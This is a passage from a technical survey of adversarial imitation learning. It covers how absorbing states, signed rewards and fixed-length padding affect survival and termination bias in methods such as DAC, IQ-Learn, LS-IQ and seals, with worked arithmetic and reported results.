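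The shortcut can do more harm if the program thins out the demonstrations. In their MuJoCo experiments, Kostrikov and colleagues followed Ho and Ermon in keeping only every twentieth step of the expert's episodes, to make imitation harder. Suppose that expert and agent behave identically and both finish a task in 100 steps. Thinning leaves five of the expert's steps. If the program then appends an absorbing step, that step makes up 1/6 of the expert's data but only 1/101 of the agent's, and its signed reward is 2.82 when it should be 0. A perfect copy of the expert would collect a total of about 280 after the ending, which gives the agent a strong reason to finish early.

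Appending the absorbing step before thinning gives the right share of absorbing steps on average, but each episode has only a 1 in 20 chance of keeping its own. With four demonstrations, the chance that none keeps it is 81%. The discriminator would then learn that only the agent's episodes end, and the agent would learn to avoid finishing.

The pseudocode does not specify the order of these two operations or any weights to compensate, so anyone who reimplements DAC for thinned data has to decide both. The problem does not arise for walking robots whose expert always reaches the time limit, because such an expert has no absorbing steps. It also does not affect the Kuka tasks, because their demonstrations were complete.

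### Methods that learn values directly

The same zero appears in methods without a separate discriminator. IQ-Learn, published in 2021, learns only a Q-function, Q(s,a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The reward is implicit in these estimates. If V(s′) is the value of the next state, the reward for a step must be the difference

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·V(s′).

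For a step into a terminal state, IQ-Learn sets V(s′) to zero, so the implicit reward of the last step is simply Q(s,a).

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this does. IQ-Learn penalizes large rewards by adding their squares to the training objective. They showed that, if the penalty covers both the expert's steps and the agent's, training amounts to a least-squares problem with two fixed targets. It pulls the implicit reward of each expert step towards r_max and that of each agent step towards r_min, where

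r_max = 1/(2αc) and r_min = −1/(2(1−α)c).

Here α is the weight of the expert's data, and c is now the strength of the penalty, not an offset. With both at 0.5, the targets are +2 and −2. If the expert and agent take a step equally often, its reward is pulled toward both targets and settles at 0. If only the agent takes it, the reward settles at −2. The result resembles a signed reward with a limited range.

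At γ = 0.99, an endless series of −2 rewards is worth −200, so an agent in a situation the expert never meets may expect a return close to −200 if it continues. IQ-Learn pulls the value of a fatal step towards −2. Ending the episode is then by far the better choice, which is another form of the termination bias caused by negative rewards.

LS-IQ, the corrected method, gives the absorbing state the value r_max/(1−γ) when the expert's episode ends and r_min/(1−γ) when the agent's does. A final step that only the agent takes has a value of −200, the lowest possible, so the agent cannot gain by ending the episode early. If the expert and agent take a final step equally often, +200 and −200 average to 0. In DAC, all endings share one absorbing state, but LS-IQ averages separately for each final step, so a fall and an arrival at the goal can have different values.

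Al-Hafez and colleagues first tried the correction on a toy task. A point starts from one of four squares and has to reach a green area in the middle. The episode ends if it enters a red area. The expert always takes the shortest path and never touches red. The agent did not reach the goal consistently with IQ-Learn's value of zero for the end of an episode, but it solved the task with the corrected value.

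Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the mechanism directly on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure whose episode ends when it falls. They trained LS-IQ with and without the corrected end value and recorded the average Q-value of steps into the absorbing state. With the correction, this value fell to −200 and the agent learned to walk. Without it, the value stayed between −2 and −6, and some runs failed. In the failed runs, ordinary steps had average values close to or below those of steps into the absorbing state, so the agent estimated falling to be at least as good as walking on. This is stronger evidence than a difference in final scores because it shows the predicted error in the runs that failed.

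The wider comparison is harder to interpret. One version of IQ-Learn did poorly on Hopper, on the two-legged Walker and on a simulated Atlas robot, where falls can end an episode. Episodes in Ant and HalfCheetah almost always run for a fixed number of steps. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect that reward bias explains the poor results on Walker and Hopper, but they chose Humanoid for the direct test because they thought those two tasks were too easy to show the effect. The poor scores on Walker and Hopper may therefore have another cause, such as runaway value estimates, which LS-IQ prevents by capping them at ±200. LS-IQ matched or beat all the methods it was compared with, but much of its advantage came from a different change, which trains every expert step towards the maximum value of +200.

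### End values in a drone planner

*RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used LS-IQ to train a drone to fly fast among obstacles. The drone plans its next ten waypoints from a depth image, its own speed and orientation, and the direction of the goal. Training episodes end when the drone hits something or reaches the goal, so terminal states are frequent.

LS-IQ made two changes to the end of the episode. First, it calculated the value of the absorbing state with the closed form, because bootstrapping it often made training unstable. Kostrikov and colleagues had found the reverse with DAC. The findings are compatible because the closed form multiplies the absorbing state's reward, which changes in DAC whenever the discriminator does but is constant in LS-IQ. The closed form in LS-IQ therefore gives the correct value from the start, and that value stays fixed during training.

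Second, Kim and colleagues lowered r_max, one of the constants for the absorbing state, from 2 to 0 and left the other, r_min, at −2. With r_max at 2, the agent had received high rewards on reaching terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles.

They compared the result with a version of LS-IQ that had the same network and settings but bootstrapped the end value and used +2 and −2. Each drone flew 30 times through simulated forests of four densities, towards a goal 60 metres ahead. The table gives the average share of the way that it covered. (Kim and colleagues label this measure in metres, but some of their values exceed 60, so it must be a percentage.)

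| Tree density | LS-IQ version | RAPID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 80 m² | 58% | 91% |
| 1 per 50 m² | 46% | 85% |
| 1 per 30 m² | 33% | 79% |
| 1 per 25 m² | 32% | 58% |

These differences are large for a change that affects only how episodes end. But the experiment changed the constants and the method of calculation together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The comparison is also less favourable to LS-IQ than it could be, because Al-Hafez and colleagues themselves use the closed form.

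The new constants bring back part of the problem that the learned end value was meant to solve. With +2 and −2, an ending that the expert and agent reach equally often has an average value of 0, the same as carrying on. With 0 and −2, its average value is −1/(1−γ), or −100 at γ = 0.99. Even a drone that flies exactly like the expert then has an incentive to delay the end of the flight, whether it would end by hitting a tree or reaching the goal. In practice, the incentive was not strong enough to keep the drone from finishing. Kim and colleagues flew it through real forests without further training, and it reached its goals at speeds of up to 8.8 metres per second.

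## Using a reward that can be positive or negative

DAC can learn a reward for the end of an episode only if the program detects terminal states and rewrites the stored episodes. A simpler approach is to use a reward that can be positive or negative, which requires no changes to the environment or the data. The agent gains reward for steps that resemble the expert's and loses reward for other steps. Jena and colleagues call such rewards neutral, and their main example is the reward used in AIRL.

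They proposed it as an alternative to DAC, to which they have three objections. A programmer may have no way to modify the environment. The agent has to match the expert in one more state, which may slow learning. And all endings lead to the same absorbing state, so an agent that fails collects the same rewards afterwards as one that succeeds. The first objection is the easiest to answer, because DAC's pseudocode changes the stored episodes, not the environment. But the program must still distinguish episodes that ended in a terminal state from those that ended at a time limit.

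### Looping and quitting with an ideal discriminator

To argue for the signed reward, Jena and colleagues return to the oracle discriminator, which now gives −R instead of 0 for any action that the expert would not take. The expert's return is still R · (1−γᵖ)/(1−γ). The rival that copies p−1 steps and then loops forever now earns

R · (1−γᵖ⁻¹)/(1−γ) − γᵖ⁻¹R + γᵖR − γᵖ⁺¹R + … = R · (1−γᵖ⁻¹)/(1−γ) − γᵖ⁻¹R/(1+γ).

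The first p−1 rewards cancel again, leaving γᵖ⁻¹R for the expert and −γᵖ⁻¹R/(1+γ) for the rival. The rival's term is negative for every γ, so looping never earns a higher return than finishing. Each detour starts with a penalty, and the reward that offsets it comes one step later, when discounting makes it count for slightly less.

An agent that ends the episode early must take at least one non-expert action, and it gives up the rewards for the rest of the path. On a ten-step path with γ = 0.99, the expert earns 9.56R. An agent that copies the expert for nine steps and then ends the episode with a non-expert action earns 7.73R, and one that quits at the first step earns −R.

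The looping proof has a gap because it assumes that one wrong step undoes only one right step. Suppose an expert climbs five rungs of a ladder and then steps onto a roof, and the agent can jump from the top rung to the ground in one step. Each jump gives a reward of −R, but the climb back gives a total of 5R. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return from the top rung is about 66R for jumping and climbing forever, compared with R for stepping onto the roof.

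A trained discriminator closes this gap. Climbing makes up five sixths of both the looping agent's steps and the expert's, so ℓ is 0 on every rung. Only the agent makes the jump, which has a large negative reward that nothing in the climb offsets. The same happens in the three-state problem from the earlier sections. Against an agent that loops once, the signed reward is 0 for entering the second room and 0.693 for leaving, but the penalty for going back is unbounded.

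### Five tasks in a grid world

Jena and colleagues tested the idea in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid rooms. Two of their five tasks have only one terminal state, the goal. In Empty, the agent walks to a green square, and in DoorKey it must first find a key and unlock a door. The other three also have wrong endings:

- GoToDoor has four doors. Opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
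- RedBlueDoors requires the agent to open a red door and then a blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still shut.
- DistShift is the room with lava from the earlier example of termination bias.

The expert was a program trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that collects fresh steps for each update. It supplied 1,000 episodes of about ten steps each. The imitators also learned with PPO. The original DAC reuses old data, and the experimenters considered it unfair to compare it with methods that don't, so they wrote a version of DAC that uses PPO. They trained three agents per method from different random seeds and tested each for 20 episodes.

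In the master's thesis *Learning to Imitate, Adapt and Communicate*, one of the three, Agrawal (2021), reports a later version with 80 test episodes per agent. The table shows its success rates.

| Task | Wrong ending | Positive | Negative | Signed | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | none | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| GoToDoor | another door | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
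| RedBlueDoors | blue door first | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| DistShift | lava | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The GoToDoor rates are the same in the workshop paper, which gives 0.91 instead of 0.96 for the signed reward on RedBlueDoors.

The positive reward clearly failed, and Agrawal's finding that these agents always stayed until the time limit confirms that survival bias was the reason. The negative reward did better on the tasks with wrong endings than its termination bias would suggest. That bias is weak in tasks of about ten steps, and a discriminator trained on 10,000 expert steps can penalize the wrong ending enough to deter the agent.

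On GoToDoor, these rates are 0.97 ± 0.15 for the signed reward, 0.93 ± 0.24 for the negative reward and 0.26 ± 0.44 for DAC. The spreads are wide because each episode counts as either 0 or 1. Any set of such results with a mean of 0.26 has a standard deviation of √(0.26 · 0.74) ≈ 0.44, however many episodes it contains. The spreads therefore don't show how much each method's three agents differed from one another. With so few agents, the difference between 0.93 and 0.97 could easily be chance, but the difference between 0.97 and 0.26 is much less likely to be.

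Agrawal also tried D − 0.5, which can be positive or negative but stays within ±0.5. It succeeded at least 95% of the time on all five tasks, so the advantage over the positive reward does not depend on the logarithms in AIRL's formula.

### Whether one absorbing state can separate success from failure

DAC's score of 0.26 on GoToDoor is close to what an agent would get by opening one of the four doors at random. This fits the objection that DAC cannot distinguish between endings. However, the discriminator still receives the last real step, and the expert never opens the wrong door.

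Suppose DAC uses the positive reward, γ is 0.99, and D is 0.5 for the expert's steps and for the absorbing state. The full return is then 69.3. If the agent opens the wrong door, the reward for that step falls from 0.693 to about 0, and later rewards stay the same. The mistake lowers the return by at most 0.69, or 1%. The signal is weak, but the right door still has the higher return.

The signal is somewhat stronger for an agent that actually chooses at random. It opens the red door a quarter as often as the expert, so the reward for opening it rises to log 5 ≈ 1.61. The difference is still only about 2% of the return. Whether the agent learns from it depends on how accurately the algorithm estimates returns. PPO subtracts its estimate of the average return before it updates the policy, so the difference of 1.61 would be visible if the estimate were accurate, but errors of a few points would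 hide it.

With the signed reward, matching steps and the absorbing state have a reward of 0, so the return for a perfect copy is 0 instead of 69.3. If D is 0.01 for opening the wrong door, the reward for that step is -4.6, and no large constant in the return obscures it. The objection therefore depends heavily on the formula, but Jena and colleagues do not name the one in their DAC. Agrawal's thesis describes DAC as a way to overcome the survival bias of the positive reward, which suggests that they used the positive one. Kostrikov and colleagues list the signed reward in their pseudocode. If the two versions do differ in this way, the MiniGrid results are evidence against a weaker form of DAC than the published one.

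DoorKey is another reason for caution. DAC succeeded only 83% of the time on this task, even though it has no wrong ending, so something other than confusion between endings must have caused failures. Agrawal suggests that the reward for the absorbing state was unstable during training.

Results also conflict on Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. An episode ends when the craft crashes or comes to rest, and a score of 200 counts as success. Agrawal reports an average score of 156 for both DAC and the positive reward without an absorbing state, 256 for the signed reward and 240 for the negative one. But Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues had found in 2020, in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, that adding a single absorbing state raised the score of the positive reward from 258 to 271, and the scores of the three other rewards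 they tried by 7 to 19 points. These gains are small compared with the variation between flights, but they don't suggest that an absorbing state is harmful when episodes can end in several ways.

The plain positive reward scored 156 in one study and 258 in the other, so the score depends heavily on the rest of the set-up. Agrawal used PPO and 100 demonstrations from a program, while Wang and colleagues used trust region policy optimization and ten human demonstrations.

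Lunar Lander may also be an easier case for a shared absorbing state than GoToDoor. An untrained agent crashes early, so the absorbing state makes up a larger share of its steps than of the expert's, and the discriminator lowers the reward for ending. Episode length thus distinguishes crashes from landings. In GoToDoor, the wrong doors are on average no closer or further away than the red one, so episode length does not distinguish wrong choices from right ones.

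A direct remedy is to have the absorbing state record how the episode ended. A program could copy the last observation into that state instead of using DAC's zeros, so that the discriminator's input shows an open red or blue door for as long as the absorbing state lasts. With the positive reward, the wrong door would then earn about 0 per step forever instead of 0.693. In a ten-step task, the mistake would reduce the return by 63, a hundred times as much as before. LS-IQ does something similar by using a separate value for each final step.

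The stronger signal from the signed reward can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. If D is 0.01 in the absorbing state after a failure, the rewards there add up to about −455. An untrained agent that nearly always fails might learn to avoid ending the episode at all before it discovers the right way to end it.

### A positive reward that ignores unfamiliar steps

Wang and colleagues wanted to reduce survival bias without using negative rewards. Their method, SAIL, multiplies the discriminator's reward by a score for how familiar a step looks. To compute the score, they train a network on the expert's data to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The trained network makes small errors on steps like the expert's and larger errors on other steps. The score falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows. An agent that hovers near the landing site, where the expert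 would have switched off the engines, should therefore earn little by staying in the air.

They tested this on a version of Lunar Lander in which only a successful landing ends the episode early. The ordinary positive reward scored −7, down from 258 in the original version, and adding an absorbing state raised this to 110. Survival bias is not the only cause of the drop, because the new version also stops ending episodes after a crash, which removes a reason to fly carefully. SAIL still scored 261 in the new version without an absorbing state, slightly above the human expert's 254.

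Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SAIL "only partially addresses the survival bias". During training, all the adversarial methods they tried alternated between landing and partly hovering. They think the likely cause is that SAIL's reward is never negative, so hovering can still earn more than landing. They did not try the signed reward, so their experiments don't show whether it would have stopped the hovering.

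### Agents that cannot yet follow the expert

The proofs for the signed reward show that the expert's path has the highest return among the complete paths compared. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm values a state by the rewards the current policy collects from there, and an untrained policy collects mostly negative rewards.

Suppose an agent takes the expert's action with probability q at each step of a very long task. With the oracle's rewards of R and −R, it earns (2q−1)R per step on average, or (2q−1)R/(1−γ) in total. If it can end the episode with a single wrong action, as a walking robot can by falling over, it loses only R. At γ = 0.99, ending the episode is therefore better whenever q is below 0.495. An agent that chooses at random among six actions can expect about −67R if it continues.

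The oracle gives a good agent close to R per step, but the signed reward from an ideal trained discriminator averages at most 0 over the agent's own steps. An agent that averages −0.05 per step is imitating quite closely, yet it can expect a total of −5 in a long episode. If the discriminator assigns a fall a D of 0.01, the reward for falling is −4.6, so falling immediately gives a higher total than continuing. The expert's policy is still the best one available, but the agent may learn to end episodes early long before it learns that policy.

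MiniGrid is a milder test of this weakness than long tasks with an easy exit would be. Its tasks are short, the demonstrations are plentiful, and in Empty and DoorKey the only early exit is the goal itself, so an incentive to quit pushes the agent toward the goal. DistShift is more demanding because walking into lava also ends the episode. If D is 0.1 at every step, a ten-step walk to the goal has a return of -21, while a two-step walk into lava has a return of -4.4. The agents with the signed reward still reached the goal 97% of the time, so an early incentive to quit does not always keep agents from learning to reach the goal.

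### Comparisons on simulated robots

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Yawei Wang, 2021) reports such a test with eight reward formulas on six tasks. Four tasks involve walking or hopping robots whose episodes end if they fall. In the other two, HalfCheetah and Reacher, the agent cannot end the episode early. The table gives returns for agents that learned with PPO from five expert episodes, scaled so that successful imitation scores about 1.

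| Task | Early ending possible | Positive | Negative | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | yes | 1.101 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Hopper | yes | 1.007 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Walker2d | yes | 1.069 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| BipedalWalker | yes | 0.966 | 0.020 | 0.324 |
| HalfCheetah | no | 1.101 | 1.104 | 1.105 |
| Reacher | no | 0.913 | 0.887 | 0.912 |

The three rewards work about equally well when the agent cannot end the episode, but only the positive reward works reliably when it can. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained with the signed and negative rewards have the same score to three decimal places. Agents that had learned different gaits would be unlikely to score the same, so these agents probably all learned to end the episode almost immediately. This is an inference, because Yawei Wang reports returns but not episode lengths, but it matches the prediction from the arithmetic for weak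 agents.

The learning algorithm matters too. On BipedalWalker, the signed reward did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, the algorithm that DAC uses, while the negative reward failed with both. Good walking can therefore be learned with the signed reward on this task, but PPO had trouble learning it, possibly because it soon discards the steps it collects. TD3 keeps learning from stored steps, so a few long episodes early in training continue to influence the policy.

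Yawei Wang also tried several new positive rewards. D, D² and √D did about as well as −log(1−D), but exp(D) failed on Ant with a score of −0.008 and reached only 0.243 on Walker2d. exp(D) ranges from 1 to 2.72, so the agent receives at least 1 for any step, including steps that look nothing like the expert's. A positive reward can thus give the agent so much for surviving that it learns little else.

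The study concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought and that the opposite bias is much more common. The choice of tasks limits this conclusion. The walking robots should stay upright as long as they can, and in HalfCheetah and Reacher the agent can't control the episode's length. None of the six tasks is like the MiniGrid tasks, where an agent fails by staying too long.

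Orsini and colleagues judged the signed reward more favourably in a large comparison, also from 2021. They covered ten tasks and four learning algorithms, and varied dozens of settings at random. For each reward they report the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the score to expect from the best of 13 random configurations. A reward that fails with many settings but works well with a few can therefore still rank highly. In the five tasks with episodes of variable length (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and a robotic hand that has to turn a pen), longer episodes go with better behaviour.

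Without an absorbing state, the positive reward did much better than the others on these five tasks. Orsini and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward's bias, rather than imitation, drove much of the learning. With an absorbing state, this advantage disappeared, and the signed reward did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained program. The negative reward was marginally behind. This agrees with the gain that Kostrikov and colleagues found when they added a learned end reward to AIRL. On tasks that reward survival, the signed reward works best when combined with an absorbing state, although Jena and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for one.

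When the demonstrations came from people, the ranking reversed, and the positive reward did best on the door and hammer tasks. Survival bias cannot be the reason, because the agent's episodes in those tasks have a fixed length. The human episodes vary in length, so an agent may be unable to match them exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the positive reward tolerates this mismatch better. The Jensen-Shannon divergence that it minimises in theory has an upper limit, while the divergence behind the signed reward becomes infinite if the agent visits any state that the expert never visits.

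## Making every episode the same length

A learned end reward and a signed reward change the agent's rewards but not the rule that ends an episode, and the agent can learn about the task from that rule alone. In MushroomRL's implementation of Hopper (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*), an episode ends by default when the robot's height drops below 0.7 or it leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way. The designers chose those limits because a hopping robot should stay upright. An agent that gets any positive reward per step has a reason to stay within them, even if the reward has nothing to do with hopping.

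Information about the goal that reaches the agent in this way is called the termination leak. The developers of the `imitation` library and its companion set of test environments, `seals`, want researchers to remove the leak by making every episode last the same number of steps. This also deals with survival and termination bias, because a constant in the reward then adds the same total to every episode.

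The idea is older than either project. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents on a reward that a network learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Because termination rules gave the agent information about the task even though it never saw the task's reward, they removed all variable-length episodes so that human feedback would be its only guidance. In the robot tasks, they replaced termination with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the feedback. In Atari games, the program still restarted the game after a loss but hid this from the agent, which experienced one continuous game. They also blacked out the score, because an agent could have read its reward off the screen.

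### Tasks that need only one bit

The imitation library's developers illustrate the leak with two standard tasks, CartPole and Mountain Car. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced, and the episode ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps. Suppose the agent receives the same reward r at every step, whatever it does. With γ = 0.99, its return is 39.5r if the pole falls after 50 steps and 99.3r if it stays up for 500. If r is positive, the best policy is to balance the pole for as long as possible. In Mountain Car, the episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill, so if r is negative, the best policy is to get there as quickly as possible.

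The demonstrations therefore only have to determine the sign of r, a single bit of information. An algorithm that guesses the sign has an even chance of being right. The developers conclude that success on such a task predicts very little about tasks with a less informative termination rule. Their argument concerns what the reward must contain, and the task may still be hard for the agent. In Mountain Car, a constant penalty provides no information about where the top is until the agent first reaches it.

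Amanda Dsouza (2022) tested the leak directly in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* by training the discriminator on the agent's steps only. The demonstrations therefore had no influence on the reward, which was negative and about the same for every observation. The agent still learned quickly in several maze and room tasks where only success ends the episode early. A version of GAIL that used the demonstrations failed, perhaps because matching the expert interfered with the leaked signal.

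In a room with lava, the agent without demonstrations learned nothing, because a quick end to the episode could mean either success or death, and one bit was not enough to distinguish them. The experiments used only three random seeds, and Dsouza could not get the same success with several strictly constant rewards that should also have worked in theory. The leak can thus be enough to learn a task, but an algorithm won't always exploit it.

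### Three versions of GAIL in *DERAIL*

In 2020, *DERAIL* showed that implementations of the same algorithm could differ widely in whether the agent learns to stay or leave. Its two early-termination tasks last at most ten steps. An agent that always stays takes all ten, one that leaves at the first opportunity takes two, and random choices average 3.9. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1, always staying scores 1 on EarlyTerm+ and about −3.3 on EarlyTerm−, while always leaving scores about −0.3 on EarlyTerm+ and 1 on EarlyTerm−.

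The experiments covered three implementations of GAIL, with 15 random seeds each and 500,000 steps per run. The versions in the open-source libraries imitation and Stable Baselines matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The version that Justin Fu published with his inverse reinforcement learning code did the opposite. The problem has only three states, and each algorithm received as many expert steps as it took itself, so a shortage of demonstrations cannot explain the failures.

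*DERAIL* also tested an algorithm that learns from comparisons, like that of Christiano and colleagues. It reached expert level in some runs and random level in others. The program compared pieces of behaviour of equal length, and since every step in these tasks has the same reward, all the pieces tied. The comparisons gave the algorithm no information, so its reward kept the values it had at the start of training, which happened to have the right sign in some runs.

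These results describe code from 2020, but they affect how to read comparisons from that period. A researcher who compared a method against GAIL on Hopper could have got a strong baseline or a useless one, depending on which version they downloaded. In Yawei Wang's experiments on Hopper, the difference covered the whole performance scale. A new method that beats GAIL on walking robots may owe its lead to a reward whose sign suits those tasks better. To judge such a comparison, a reader needs to know each method's reward formula, how each program treats terminal states, and whether the tasks favour long or short episodes.

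### Why correcting the reward leaves the leak open

DAC removes the preference for long or short episodes that the reward formula creates. The developers of the imitation library object that this merely lets every algorithm exploit equally well what the end of an episode reveals about the task.

In CartPole, an expert that balances the pole until the time limit never enters the absorbing state, while an agent that drops the pole enters it in every episode. The discriminator can separate the two using only DAC's absorbing-state indicator, without learning anything about angles or speeds. The agent then learns to avoid ending the episode, which is all the task requires. The sign of the reward for ending now comes from the demonstrations, as Kostrikov and colleagues wanted, but a high score on CartPole still shows only that the algorithm learned that sign.

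The developers enforce their view by making the library stop with an error if a user trains GAIL, AIRL or the algorithm for human comparisons on a task whose episodes vary in length. The user can override this by setting allow_variable_horizon to True, but the developers do not officially support doing so. They also won't optimise their algorithms for such tasks, because the gains "would not represent real progress".

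They accept three reasons for overriding the error. A researcher may want to study the bias, as *DERAIL* does. A programmer may want to check that the code still runs on tasks with episodes of varying length. Or the termination rule may be trivial compared with the behaviour to learn, as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls over. In the third case, they ask researchers to disclose the leak prominently.

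The check does not apply to behavioural cloning or to DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner visits. Both methods learn from individual steps and never add up rewards over an episode, so neither gives the learner an incentive to lengthen or shorten one.

### Letting the simulation run on

In some tasks, every episode is already the same length. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page, for example, lists a time limit of 1,000 steps as the only way an episode ends. For other tasks, the *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes "renovated" environments without episode boundaries or other hidden sources of reward information.

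For walking robots, seals switches off the rule that ends an episode after a fall. The robot then lies on the ground until time runs out, unless it manages to get up. In the earlier example, the agent hops exactly like the expert for 100 steps and then falls, and D is near 0.5 for almost every step if the fall ends the episode. If the episode instead runs for 1,000 steps, the agent spends 900 of them on the ground. Hopping then makes up all of the expert's steps but a tenth of the agent's, so an ideal discriminator outputs 0.91 for hopping, and the signed reward for hopping rises from about 0 to 2.3.

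Recordings of an expert that never falls need no changes, because the old rule never cut them short. If the expert sometimes fell, someone has to record those episodes again to capture what happens after the fall. The task also changes. A robot that could never crawl under the old rule may now learn to crawl, and scores are no longer comparable with those on the standard version.

Continuing an episode makes less sense after a success. An expert that has learned to drive to the top of a hill has never had to choose what to do there, and its recordings end when it arrives.

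### Padding with a constant state

For such tasks, seals offers a wrapper, a piece of code between the task and the learning algorithm. When the task ends, the wrapper hides the ending from the algorithm and adds padding steps that return the same observation until the time limit. By default, these steps repeat the last real observation, ignore the agent's actions, and add 0 to the task's own score. An agent that reaches the top in Mountain Car in 99 steps therefore still scores −99. The discriminator computes the imitation reward separately, from both the real steps and the padding steps.

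The demonstrations need the same padding, to the same length. A programmer can add it to old recordings without the expert's help, provided the recordings show which episodes the termination rule ended and which hit a time limit. The common length must be at least that of the longest demonstration, so 200 steps would be too short for the door and hammer tasks of Orsini and colleagues.

A padded state is an absorbing state stored at every step from the end of the episode up to a fixed limit, whereas DAC stores only one absorbing step per finished episode. Padding gives all episodes the same length, so a step's share of the data is proportional to how many times it occurs per episode. The discriminator can therefore distinguish an agent that does something twice from an expert that does it once.

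In the three-state problem, padded to ten steps, the expert spends eight steps in the constant state and the agent that loops once spends six. An ideal discriminator facing that agent gives these positive rewards:

| Step | Expert, per episode | Agent, per episode | Positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the second room | 1 | 2 | 0.405 |
| Going back | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving | 1 | 1 | 0.693 |
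| Constant state | 8 | 6 | 0.847 |

With padding and γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 7.51 and the path with one loop has a return of 6.24. Without padding, the path with the loop has the higher return.

The wrapper repeats the last observation, which also keeps successful endings distinguishable from failed ones, whereas DAC uses the same row of zeros for both. Repeating the observation works for images too, where Dsouza points out that an extra indicator may be hard to add or train.

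But padding leaves much of the leak in place. An expert that reaches the top of Mountain Car in 99 steps of a 200-step episode spends the other 101 motionless there. An agent that has never reached the top has no such steps, so the discriminator can tell the two apart by that frozen observation alone, much as it can with DAC's indicator. The developers' complaint about DAC therefore applies to their own wrapper too. Equal length does guarantee that a constant reward favours no policy, so an agent cannot succeed without learning something from the demonstrations. In theory, DAC guarantees this too, but its program must first estimate the value of the ending correctly.

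Padding also leaves the agent choosing actions that have no effect on the environment. Dsouza notes that actions stay available in the fixed-length version of CartPole, although it is unclear which one is best after the goal. These actions can still affect the reward if the discriminator takes actions as input. If the expert's padding always contains the same action and the agent's contains random ones, the discriminator will penalise the agent for this irrelevant difference. Recording the same fixed action in both sets of padding avoids this.

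A second wrapper in seals starts the next episode immediately and hides the boundary, as Christiano and colleagues did for Atari. Losing a game then sends the agent back to the start but never stops its rewards. The demonstrations need to be joined in the same way, so they contain sudden jumps from the end of one game to the start of the next. In the Atari versions, the score also gives away information unless the programmer covers it, and seals has a wrapper for that too.

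After any of these conversions, episodes end only at a time limit. When an episode reaches that limit, the program should still use its estimate of the next state's value. This is the usual practice, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows it. If the program sets the estimate to zero instead, the agent will learn to treat ordinary states as worthless just because the time limit was reached there.

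### Tasks that really end

The most obvious objection is that an environment may finish well before any length imposed on it. A user raised this in an AI Stack Exchange discussion titled *why could there be information leak if we do not use fixed horizons*, and the reply was to pad each episode up to an upper limit. Padding works even on a physical robot, where letting the task continue is often impossible, as with the robot that has broken its glass. The program only has to add extra steps to its records.

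Wasted data is a more serious problem. The developers of the imitation library acknowledge that early endings speed up reinforcement learning, because they remove steps in which the outcome is already certain. Suppose an untrained Hopper falls after 20 steps. In a million simulated steps, it gets 50,000 attempts if each fall ends the episode, but only 1,000 if every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and in that case it spends 98% of its time on the ground. Padding short episodes with copies of their last observation avoids the extra simulation, but the copies fill the discriminator's data. If a ten-step task is padded to 100 steps, they make up 90% of the expert's data.

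*MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to reproduce recorded movements, ends episodes early for this reason. An episode stops if the body's position, orientation or joint angles stray too far from the recording, since the animal could not recover and further steps would be wasted. It also stops if the simulator starts to produce invalid numbers, since there is nothing left to simulate. Most of this rule comes from the recordings, so an agent that learns from it to stay close to them is still learning from the expert, but through the termination rule rather than the reward.

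The designer may also want the agent to have the information that termination leaks. The designer of a walking robot, for example, knows that it should not fall and has no reason to make it infer this from a few recordings. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) explicitly treats termination as a one-bit signal of failure for agents that learn to reach goals. It finds that earlier methods overestimate risky behaviour because they ignore the part of the occupancy measure after failure. Two corrections for this missing mass improved both survival and success in navigation and locomotion tasks.

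How much an agent can learn from a one-bit signal depends on the rule behind it. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study robots with a supervisor who presses an emergency stop when something goes wrong. In their version of the lunar lander, the supervisor stops a craft that descends too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground. When they combined the signal with an earlier policy, which could come from behavioural cloning, the craft landed.

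The developers' advice to fix episode lengths is sound for benchmarks, because a termination rule distorts the measurement of how well an algorithm learns from demonstrations. But an engineer who just wants a robot to do one task has little reason to follow it, since a good termination rule helps the robot learn and fixing the lengths may remove that help.

### Episode length in recent theory and practice

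In most recent theory, the agent cannot affect how long it collects rewards. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) gives every episode a fixed length H, while *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses episodes that never end. When a robot can end an episode early by falling, the guarantees apply only if a programmer converts the task to one of these settings or supplies a correct value for the ending.

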